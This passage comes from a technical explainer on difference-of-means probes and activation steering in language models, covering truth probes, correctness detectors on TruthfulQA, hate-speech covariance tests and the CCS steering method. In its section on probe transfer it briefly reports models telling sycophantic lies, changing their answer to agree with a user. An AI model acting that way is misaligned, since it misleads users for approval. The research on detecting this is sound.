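An optional correction replaces the score with $\theta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}x$, the projection on the Fisher direction. Marks and Tegmark used it only for new statements from the dataset used to compute the means. A covariance computed from statements about cities describes how those statements vary and may be wrong for statements about Spanish words.

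### Two overlapping features

Marks and Tegmark use a toy case to explain why a good classifier need not point along the feature it detects. The model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not perpendicular. The two-class example from the first section fits this description if each activation has the form

$$x=t\,(2,0)+s\,(1,1)+\epsilon .$$

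Here $t$ is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The unrelated feature $s$ has mean 0 and variance 3 in both classes, and the noise $\epsilon$ has variance 1 in every direction. This gives the same means and $\Sigma_W$ as before.

The unrelated feature $s$ averages out of both means, so their difference, $(2,0)$, points along the truth direction. The best classifier uses $(4,-3)$ instead. With the score $x_1$, a true statement adds 2 and each unit of $s$ adds 1, while with $4x_1-3x_2$, a true statement adds 8 and each unit of $s$ still adds only 1. The second coordinate carries no information about truth by itself, but it helps to estimate $s$. The classifier uses it to cancel most of that feature's effect, which raises accuracy from 69% to 78%.

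Marks and Tegmark prove that, for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression finds this corrected direction. When a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights instead approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Perfect separation is common when there are more dimensions than examples.

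A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* shows that the two directions coincide if and only if the difference of means is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, so that it lies along one of the axes of the ellipse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a *filter* and the direction in which the activations move a *pattern*. Multiplying the filter by the covariance recovers the pattern, and in the example $\Sigma_W(4,-3)^\top=(7,0)^\top$.

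In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the direction $(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $\theta$ is the difference of class means. A small $\lambda$ makes full use of the covariance, and increasing it moves the direction toward $\theta$.

### When the difference of means picks up something else

The difference of means recovers the truth direction in the toy case only because the other feature has the same average in both classes. In real datasets, the averages often differ. For example, most true statements of the form "The city of Beijing is in China" name a city and a country that are closely associated. If the statements contain "not", the false ones name the closely associated pairs.

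Suppose the difference of means is $\theta_t+\theta_f$ for ordinary statements, where $\theta_t$ comes from truth and $\theta_f$ from association. For negated statements it would be $\theta_t-\theta_f$. If the two parts are equally long, these two differences are perpendicular. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that ordinary and negated statements about cities separated along roughly perpendicular directions. Averaging the two differences cancels $\theta_f$, which may be why training on both kinds of statement improved the probes on other datasets.

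In the two larger models, mass-mean probes generalized about as well as logistic regression. Probes trained on number comparisons in both directions ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly with every method Marks and Tegmark used. In the smallest model, the mass-mean probe did worse than the other probes.

Difference-of-means directions can also be more stable than the weights of trained probes. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions estimated from separate halves of a set of topics. For one model's English data, the agreement between halves was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. The comparison used only one regularization strength, and a different one might have made the probes more stable.

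### Two means for correct and incorrect answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how simple a detector of correct answers can be. They passed correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, through 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Because every question appears in both classes, its topic cancels out when one class mean is subtracted from the other, but it still adds to the variability within each class.

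Cho and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions with *partial least squares* (PLS), which finds directions that covary with the label. They then scored each answer by its distance to the two class means. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions in every model. In GPT-2, the AUROC of a probe in the reduced space fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, probably because the extra dimensions fitted noise in the training data.

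In eight dimensions, the distance to two means matched a trained linear probe to within 0.02 AUC in all nine models that Cho and colleagues compared. Mahalanobis distance, which takes the covariance into account, was slightly worse than plain distance in all nine. Results for five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Difference of means, all dimensions | Linear probe after PLS | Two means after PLS | Mahalanobis distance after PLS |
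|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.719 | 0.757 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.808 | 0.846 | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.842 | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.918 |

Without PLS, the difference of means reached 0.72 to 0.91 AUC across the nine models, so most of the signal is a shift between the means of the original activations. In a direct comparison, PLS added 0.03 to 0.08 AUC.

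Cho and colleagues conclude that modelling the covariance brings no improvement, but PLS has already used the covariance. The first PLS component is the difference of class means, apart from any rescaling of the coordinates. To find the second component, PLS subtracts from each coordinate the part that the first component predicts, which depends on how the coordinates covary.

In the two-dimensional example, the first component is $x_1$. It predicts $0.6x_1$ for the second coordinate, so the second component is $0.6x_1-x_2$. Assigning each input to the nearer class mean in these new coordinates classifies 75% of inputs correctly, compared with 69% for the original difference of means and 78% for the Fisher direction. The covariance still affects this rule, because PLS uses it to choose the coordinates. The comparison after PLS therefore shows only that a further correction for the covariance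 adds little.

Cho and colleagues also tried more flexible rules on Qwen2-7B. Giving each class its own covariance raised the AUC from 0.910 for logistic regression to 0.921. Splitting each class with K-means and using two or three means per class gave lower AUCs of 0.886 and 0.897. They take these lower scores as direct evidence that each class forms a single cluster. But K-means may split a class by topic, which would not help separate correct from incorrect answers, and each smaller group has a noisier mean. All these differences are smaller than the standard deviation across test folds, about 0.04.

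A stronger argument for the two-mean rule is that it needs little data. With 25 labelled examples from GPT-2, it reached 0.69 AUC and the trained probe reached 0.68. With 400 examples from Qwen2-7B, the rule reached 0.907 and the probe 0.894.

### Why a probe can fail on another dataset

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on three other question-answering datasets, where their average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but stayed below 0.57 in the three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were the smallest and the only ones without instruction tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

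On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, most TruthfulQA probes did much worse than chance, with AUCs as low as 0.18. A probe trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher. Cho and colleagues point out that the two probe directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. The angle alone doesn't explain an AUC of 0.18, which means the TruthfulQA probe usually ranked the examples in the wrong order.

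A covariance-weighted cosine helps to explain such reversals. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare two probe directions $u$ and $v$ with

$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the total covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Two perpendicular directions can have strongly correlated scores, positively or negatively, if the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

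In Llama-3.3-70B, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The figure is high partly by construction, because a probe whose scores agree with a good probe's scores will usually rank the examples well too. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can explain a failure afterward but doesn't remove the need for labels from that dataset.

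Ying and colleagues found much better transfer in some cases. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists, though training on a single dataset may not find it.

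### Whose answer the label records

Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, so the model was likely to classify each one correctly as true or false. If a model is often wrong, researchers have to decide whether to label each activation with the correct answer or the model's answer.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions whose 62 possible answers were countries, cities, languages and sports. He averaged each model's activations over all the questions to which it gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If a model wrongly said that an Argentine writer came from Chile, the activation for that question counted towards the mean for Chile. Rana computed the means from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and tested them on questions about the rest.

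At 90% of the way through the network, the nearest mean identified the model's own answer for 86 to 94% of questions. When Rana grouped the activations by the right answer instead, the nearest mean identified the right answer for 61 to 75%. (These distances give equal weight to each of the 128 leading principal components, because a few coordinates would otherwise dominate.)

The gap alone doesn't prove that activations follow the model's answer, because each kind of mean has a different target. Rana also looked at questions on which two models disagreed. When their answers first became easy to read, in 66 to 88% of cases each model's activation was closer to its mean for the answer it gave than to its mean for the other model's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, means computed from one type of question, such as where people are citizens, also identified 91% of answers to other types.

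Grouping the same activations by the right answer instead of the model's own answer can make the classes look closer together and more scattered. Suppose activations gather around the model's own answer, and the means for two answers are a distance $d$ apart. If the model is right with probability $p$ whichever answer is correct, grouping by the right answer reduces the distance between the means to $(2p-1)d$ and adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance within each class along the line between them. At 70% accuracy, the distance shrinks to $0.4d$ and the added variance is $0.21d^2$.

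The activations also contained some information about right answers that the models failed to give. The models answered 48 to 67% of questions correctly, while the means based on right answers identified the right answer somewhat more often. When a model gave a wrong answer but later picked the right one from a list, the right answer's mean had typically been the nearest or second nearest to the activation at the layer where answers first became readable.

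The gap between activations and stated answers is much larger on TruthfulQA. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUC of 0.48, while the distance from its activations to two class means had an AUC of 0.93. The model may represent the truth and still state the misconception, or the probes may detect differences in how people wrote the correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length, but their probes transferred poorly to other datasets, which suggests that the probes rely partly on something specific to TruthfulQA.

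### Hate speech and small differences between means

Hate speech is harder to label because trained annotators often disagree about it. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared 100 hateful tweets about the 2020 US presidential election with 100 non-hateful ones. They ran each tweet through GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large and averaged the final-layer activations over the tweet. For reference, they used the same method to compare sentences about computer science with lines from Shakespeare, and sentences about information security with sentences about the theory of computation.

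They divided the average cosine distance between sentences in different classes by the average distance between sentences in the same class. A ratio of 1 indicates no separation. They also compared the two covariance matrices after reducing the activations to 50 principal components:

$$\tilde F=\frac{\lVert\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2\rVert_F}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\Sigma_1\rVert_F+\lVert\Sigma_2\rVert_F\right)},$$

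where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. To find out how large $\tilde F$ is by chance, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times and recalculated it. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B first and BERT-large second.

| Classes | Cosine distance ratio | Covariance difference $\tilde F$ | $p$-value for $\tilde F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | below 0.001 / below 0.001 |
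| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | below 0.001 / below 0.001 |
| Hate and no hate | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither the means nor the covariances reliably distinguish the hateful tweets. The ratios do show that the means differ very little compared with the total scatter. For activations scaled to length 1, the ratio equals $1+1/V_{12}$, where $V_{12}$ is the CDNV. A ratio of 1.012 therefore corresponds to a CDNV of about 83, compared with 2.5 for a ratio of 1.4. Even this small excess over 1 may not be real, because the ratio would rise to 1.010 simply if the within-class average included each tweet's zero distance to itself.

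However, the difference between means can be useful even when the ratio is close to 1. Like CDNV, the ratio includes scatter that needn't affect a linear probe. In the earlier example with 1,000 directions, where a threshold was 93% accurate, the ratio would be only 1.0045. Training a probe and testing it on new tweets would show more directly whether the difference is useful.

Disagreement over labels may also have reduced the difference. If one label in five is wrong in each class, and the errors are unrelated to the activations, the gap between the means falls to 60% of its true size, and the squared gap, which determines the ratio, falls to 36%.

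### Fifty dimensions from 100 sentences

A covariance matrix in 50 dimensions has 1,275 distinct entries. An estimate from 100 sentences per class is invertible but inaccurate. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix would range from about 0.1 to 2.9, so a spherical cloud of activations would look strongly elongated.

This noise also inflates the measured difference between two covariances. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and $n$ samples each, a rough calculation gives

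$$\tilde F^2\approx\frac{2a}{1+a},\qquad a=\frac{\mathrm{PR}+1}{n-1},$$

where PR is the true participation ratio. For round clouds in 50 dimensions with 100 samples each, $\tilde F$ would be about 0.82 even though the true difference is zero. With a participation ratio of 8, it would be about 0.41, close to the 0.416 that Ponde and colleagues found for hate speech in GPT-OSS-20B. Increasing the sample to 1,000 sentences per class would lower the values from 0.82 to 0.31 and from 0.41 to 0.13.

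The shuffled labels provide a fair comparison because the shuffled groups are equally noisy, so the test is good evidence that the covariances differ for computer science and Shakespeare, although writing style may explain part of the difference. For hate speech, the evidence of a difference is weak ($p=0.025$ in one model and $p=0.130$ in the other). These results aren't good evidence that the covariances are equal either, since a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference. Adding an instruction to classify the tweet gave $p$-values of 0.058 and 0.165.

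Ponde and colleagues also report that covariance accounts for 93 to 94% of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Gaussian models of the two hate-speech classes, which they take as confirmation that the means contribute almost nothing. But one would expect a similar share even if the classes didn't differ. The calculation uses the inverse covariance, and an estimate of it from 100 samples in 50 dimensions is too large by a factor of about two. For two identical Gaussian classes, sampling noise would produce an average divergence of about 28, with roughly 96% of it coming from the covariance term.

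### A shift, a change of shape, or neither

Class means differ when the label correlates with some feature of the activations. They differ clearly between true and false simple statements, and between the answers a model is about to give. A linear probe tested on new examples can detect such a difference, but only tests on other datasets can show whether the feature is the one the label names.

Two classes have different shapes when their activations vary differently around their means. To test for this, one can remove the difference between the means with a method such as LEACE, then train a nonlinear classifier on what remains. If the classifier still predicts the label on new examples, the classes differ in more than their means. In Qwen2-7B, using a separate covariance for each class raised AUC by about 0.01, which suggests that any such difference between correct and incorrect answers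 is small.

If both tests fail with plenty of data, the label probably has little effect on the activations at that layer. The hate-speech experiment found no large shift and no consistent change of shape, but it doesn't justify that conclusion because it used only 200 tweets and final-layer averages and could have missed smaller differences.

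## Steering a language model with a difference of means

*Steering*, unlike a mass-mean probe, changes the model's computation. It adds the difference of two class means to the activation, and the later layers compute the next token from the result. It adds the same vector to every activation, however much activations vary within each class.

### Adding a vector during generation

Take a harmless trait such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. One test question offers 10 dollars right now, labelled B, or 100 dollars after a week, labelled A. The standard method, *contrastive activation addition*, works as follows:

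1. Append the answer that matches the behaviour (B) to the question, and record the activation at that answer token at one layer.
2. Do the same with the other answer (A), and subtract the second activation from the first.
3. Average these differences over many questions. This gives the *steering vector* $s$.
4. While the model generates text, add a multiple of $s$ to the activation at that layer at every step.

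In symbols, with $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the two activations of question $i$,

$$s=\frac1n\sum_i\left(a_i^+-a_i^-\right)=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad a\;\mapsto\;a+\lambda s .$$

With $\lambda=1$, adding the difference of means moves the mean of the non-matching activations onto the mean of the matching ones, but it doesn't change their scatter. If the two classes have different covariances or subgroups, the shifted activations will still be distributed differently from the matching ones.

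In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested the method on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's preferences and attitudes. He computed each vector at layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 questions, and tested it on 500 others. To measure the effect, he took the model's score for the matching answer minus its score for the other answer, and recorded how much this difference rose when he added the vector with $\lambda=1$.

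The average effect was positive, but steering lowered the difference for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

For a small $\lambda$, steering changes a question's score difference by roughly $\lambda\,g^\top s$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score difference with respect to the activation. The vector $s$ is the same for every question but $g$ isn't, so steering can raise the score difference for some questions and lower it for others. A bias towards one answer label is enough to cause this. Suppose the vector adds 1 in favour of the matching answer and 2 in favour of B, whether or not B is the matching answer. The score difference then rises by 3 when the matching answer is B and falls by 1 when it is A. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found such biases towards particular answer positions and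 tokens.

### What cancels in the average

Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference $a_i^+-a_i^-$ and $\theta_i$ for its angle to the steering vector. Taking the inner product of $s$ with the average that defines it gives

$$\lVert s\rVert=\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\cos\theta_i .$$

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the steering vector is shorter than they are. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. Within a dataset, the differences had similar lengths. If their lengths were equal, the average cosine between a difference and the steering vector would be the reciprocal of this ratio, or about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest. The steering vector would then account for about a quarter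 of the squared length of a typical difference in the easiest datasets and less than a sixteenth in the hardest.

Some of the cancellation in the average is desirable because it removes effects unrelated to the behaviour. If A is the matching answer for half of the questions and B for the rest, the effect of reading "B" instead of "A" enters half of the differences with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, so it cancels. Suppose each difference is $b\pm t$, where $b$ comes from the behaviour, $t$ comes from the answer label, and the two are perpendicular. If $t$ is about 3.9 times as long as $b$, each difference is four times as long as the average, even though the behaviour has the same direction in every question.

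In other cases the average loses something useful. For example, the model might represent impatience about money along $(1,0)$ and impatience about food along $(0,1)$. The average, $(0.5,0.5)$, is at 45 degrees to both. The direction and length of the steering vector aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun asked whether the activations used to compute a vector predict how well it will steer. His first predictor is *directional agreement*, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The second is separation along the *difference-of-means line*, the line through the two class means. He projected all activations on this line and computed the discriminability index

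$$d'=\frac{\text{gap between the projected means}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2\right)}},$$

where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of the two classes along the line. It is directional CDNV turned upside down: $1/d'^2$ equals the average of the two classes' directional CDNVs. In the two-class example from the first section, $d'=1$.

Across the 36 datasets, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect, the share of reversals, and a ranking based on how steeply the effect grows with $\lambda$. Datasets with more agreement or more separation tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals. These correlations could still be modest, because with 36 datasets a rank correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

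Either predictor can also be high when the other is low. Suppose every difference is exactly $(2,0)$, but each question shifts both of its activations equally along the line, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 5 across questions. Agreement is then perfect, but $d'$ is only 0.4. Steering would work ideally, since adding $s$ moves each non-matching activation exactly to its partner. If instead half of the differences are $(2,10)$ and half are $(2,-10)$, with no scatter along the line, the classes separate perfectly along it, but agreement is about 0.2. Agreement depends on which activations are paired, but the steering vector and $d'$ do not.

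Braun's reading is that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. He acknowledges that his evidence is correlational, and one of his own experiments makes me-too explanations based on agreement harder to accept. He computed vectors from six further kinds of prompt, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. With instructions and no appended answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full data. These vectors steered no better than the others. The same instruction precedes every question in a dataset, so part of the agreement may come from the instruction's wording. (His test questions used the format of the original prompts, which could have put the new vectors at a disadvantage.)

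### How much the vector depends on the sample

With the original prompts, most datasets needed about 100 pairs before the vector had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. This roughly matches the standard error formula. If the differences are four times as long as their true average, the average of 100 of them should have a cosine of about 0.93 with the true average.

*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) had earlier proposed representing a concept by a Gaussian distribution of vectors. The method trains many linear probes on random subsets of the examples, fits a Gaussian to their weight vectors, and draws steering vectors from near its centre. Larger subsets give more similar probes, and so a narrower Gaussian. The width therefore reflects uncertainty about the direction, and it can be small even when the activations scatter widely.

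### Overlap on the line through the means

In the datasets that were hardest to steer, the matching and non-matching activations overlapped heavily when projected onto the difference-of-means line. The overlap almost disappeared when Braun projected the same activations onto the Fisher direction or the weights of a logistic regression. The two-class example shows how correcting for the covariance can reduce such overlap.

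However, Braun fitted these classifiers to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and then projected those same activations. With so many more dimensions than points, even randomly assigned labels would nearly always be perfectly separable. Checking whether the separation is real would require projecting activations left out of the fit. Across datasets, $d'$ along the Fisher direction had no significant correlation with $d'$ along the difference-of-means line, which could also indicate overfitting.

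Even a well-estimated Fisher direction may be the wrong vector to add. In the toy case from the previous section, truth moves an activation along $(2,0)$ and an unrelated feature moves it along $(1,1)$. The Fisher direction splits into these two parts as

$$(4,-3)=3.5\,(2,0)-3\,(1,1).$$

Adding the vector to an activation makes it look more like the activation for a true statement, but also removes three units of the unrelated feature. Subtracting that feature helps a classifier but is an unwanted side effect in steering.

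### How far apart the two directions can be

A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) limits the angle between the difference of means $v$ and the Fisher direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}v$:

$$\cos\angle\left(v,\Sigma_W^{-1}v\right)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_W)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_W)} .$$

The *condition number* $\kappa$ is the largest variance in any direction, $\lambda_{\max}$, divided by the smallest, $\lambda_{\min}$. Let $u$ be $v$ scaled to length 1. The cosine between $v$ and $\Sigma_W^{-1}v$ is then $u^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}u$ divided by $\lVert\Sigma_W^{-1}u\rVert$. The numerator is at least $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and the denominator is at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$, so the cosine is at least $1/\kappa$.

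In the two-class example, $\kappa=7$, so the bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.14, or an angle of at most 82 degrees. The actual cosine is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. The bound is loose because no single $u$ both minimizes the numerator and maximizes the denominator. The best possible bound is $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.66 here.

When the scatter is very elongated, either bound allows almost any angle below 90 degrees. With $\kappa=10{,}000$, the lemma guarantees a cosine of at least 0.0001, and the best possible bound is 0.02. Regularizing the covariance by adding a positive multiple of the identity matrix lowers $\kappa$. The lemma therefore justifies treating the two directions as interchangeable only when the scatter is fairly round or the regularization is strong.

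### Using the scatter of other classes

The confounds that affect mass-mean probes also affect steering. If the examples of joyful writing are mostly about holidays, adding the vector may make the model write about holidays as well as sound joyful. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Contrastive Covariance Steering* (CCS), which is meant to filter out such confounds by comparing the target class with many other classes.

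The first step subtracts the average of all the class means from the target mean, $\delta_t=\mu_t-\mu_G$, instead of subtracting the mean of one neutral class. With two classes, the result is half the ordinary difference of means, so this choice changes the direction only when there are more than two.

Next, they compute the scatter of each class around the common centre $\mu_G$:

$$S_c=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top .$$

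This is the within-class covariance plus a term for the displacement of the class mean. For the target class $t$, they then subtract the average scatter of the other classes, weighted by a number $r$:

$$A_t=S_t-r\,\underset{c\neq t}{\mathrm{Ave}}\;S_c .$$

Along a direction $u$, the value $u^\top A_tu$ is large if the target varies along $u$, or lies far from the centre along it, and the other classes do neither. Xenos and colleagues keep the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $W_t$. The steering vector is the part of the displacement that lies in their span:

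$$v_t=W_tW_t^\top\delta_t .$$

Like the Fisher direction, CCS uses covariance to correct a difference of means. The Fisher direction gives less weight to directions in which the target class varies widely, whereas CCS favours them through $A_t$. Favouring them makes sense if the variation reflects the concept, such as the range from mild to intense joy, but it could backfire if the joyful examples merely vary more in length than the others do. CCS also keeps some directions unchanged and drops the rest, while the Fisher direction rescales every component.

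In the two-class example, the classes have equal covariances and opposite displacements, so their scatter matrices are identical and $A_t=(1-r)S_t$. At $r=1$, $A_t$ is zero and all directions score equally. For $k=1$, when $r$ is above 1, the method picks the direction in which $S_t$ is smallest, roughly $(1,-1.18)$, and projecting on it classifies 74% of inputs correctly. When $r$ is below 1, it picks roughly $(1,0.85)$, which gives 61%. The Fisher direction gives 78%. CCS therefore relies on the classes having different scatter, or on a good choice of $r$.

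### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes unwanted content by deliberately introducing some into the training data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics. In another of the same size, about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

They compared the unprojected displacement $\delta_t$ with CCS and with an "oracle" that uses the topic labels to delete the topic direction from $\delta_t$. With the skewed examples, the unprojected vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its benchmark score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score with the natural mix. The oracle scored 0.583.

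CCS came close to the oracle without access to topic labels, which is good evidence that scatter in other classes can reveal a confound. But the method should handle this kind of confound best, because it penalizes a topic direction when the other classes vary along it, and instructions for other concepts can be about anything. The skew also moves the target mean along the topic direction, which raises that direction's score. If the squared displacement is 9, the target's variance along the direction is 1 and the average scatter of the other classes is 12, the score is $9+1-12=-2$ at $r=1$ and $9+1-6=4$ at $r=0.5$.

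### Benchmark scores and plain prompting

Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models and four benchmarks. It scored highest among the steering methods in all twelve combinations. On AxBench its score was 48 to 70% above that of the next best method and 75 to 151% above plain difference-of-means steering. The results for Gemma-2-9B include a comparison with *prompting*, which just asks the model in words to express the concept:

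| Method | AxBench (0 to 2) | Truthfulness | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The AxBench score combines how strongly a response expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction. Prompting beat every steering method on AxBench in all three models, but CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks. Many AxBench concepts are topics, which are easy to request in words. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell over 20-turn conversations on five AxBench concepts, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with CCS.

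Language models judged most of these responses. In a check on AxBench, 23 people rated 296 responses, and their ratings ranked the five methods they saw in the same order as the model judge's. CCS has two settings, $k$ and $r$, that plain difference-of-means steering lacks, and the headline results use values tuned for each concept. With $k=32$ and $r=1$ for every concept, CCS still beat the other steering methods in ten of the twelve combinations.

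With those fixed settings, the method scored 89.3 for truthfulness on Gemma, compared with 84.8 for the plain difference of means. If the truthful and untruthful sentences are the only two classes, the displacements cancel at $r=1$ and $A_t$ reduces to the difference between the two within-class covariances. The method then chooses its subspace using only the directions in which truthful sentences vary more than untruthful ones.

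Xenos and three of the four co-authors list the company Tavus.io as an affiliation. They plan to release their code and data once the paper is accepted, and the results still need independent replication.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects

If adding a vector reliably changes a model's output in the intended way, the later layers respond to that vector. This is causal evidence, which a probe's accuracy can't provide. But vectors that steer equally well can point in very different directions, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the direction the model itself uses for the behaviour.

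*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, compared the vectors from the seven kinds of prompt. Their average steering effects were similar, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The approximation $\lambda\,g^\top s$ may explain this, because only the part of $s$ along the gradient $g$ changes the score difference. For example, suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.26 along $g$, and the rest of one is perpendicular to the rest of the other. They would have the same effect and a cosine of 0.07.

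A shared component can't be the whole explanation. In Braun's thesis, datasets that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others, but the effects on individual questions matched much less well. For some pairs of prompt types, the correlation across questions was negative. The vectors probably affect the answers in partly different ways, some of which may have little to do with the behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* warns that a vector may work only because of spurious features of the prompt template.

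A vector that shifts a model's choice between A and B on a multiple-choice question might do nothing useful when the model writes an essay. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post, criticises the field for relying on multiple-choice questions. AxBench avoids this problem because its responses are free text.

When a steering vector fails, the model may lack a consistent direction for the behaviour, or the examples may have given a poor estimate of one that exists. Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. In the planted-topic test, however, changing the examples while keeping the model and concepts the same cut the unprojected vector's score by nearly half.

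## Uncertainty about a class mean and about a single input

Braun's steering vectors varied with the sample because an average over a finite sample only estimates the class mean. Within-class scatter determines how uncertain that estimate is and provides the unit for judging whether a single new activation is unusual. A classifier's confidence only compares the classes with one another, so it measures neither the uncertainty of a class mean nor how unusual an input is.

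### How noise inflates the distance between two means

Because brain responses vary from trial to trial, neuroscientists average over repeated presentations of a stimulus and compute distances between the averages. Write each estimated mean as the true mean plus an error, $\hat\mu_a=\mu_a+e_a$ and $\hat\mu_b=\mu_b+e_b$. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+2(\mu_a-\mu_b)^\top(e_a-e_b)+\lVert e_a-e_b\rVert^2 .$$

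The middle term averages to zero. In the last term, the product of the two errors also averages to zero if the samples are independent, but the squared length of each error doesn't. By the standard error formula, what remains is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_a)}{n_a}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_b)}{n_b}.$$

Suppose two groups, each with 100 activations, come from the same distribution, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. The true means are identical, but the expected squared distance between the sample means is $40.96+40.96\approx82$, so they appear about 9 units apart. Repeating the experiment wouldn't expose the error, because for Gaussian data the measured distance varies by only about 0.1 between repetitions. Even with 10,000 activations per group, the measured distance would be about 0.9.

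The bias also makes measured distances larger in a noisy brain region than in a quiet one with the same true distances, and makes a language model's rare tokens seem further from everything else than its common tokens do. It makes CDNV too low. Two identical classes have an infinite CDNV, but with $n$ samples each, the measured value is about $n$, or $n/2$ under the 2021 definition, which has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator.

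### Crossnobis

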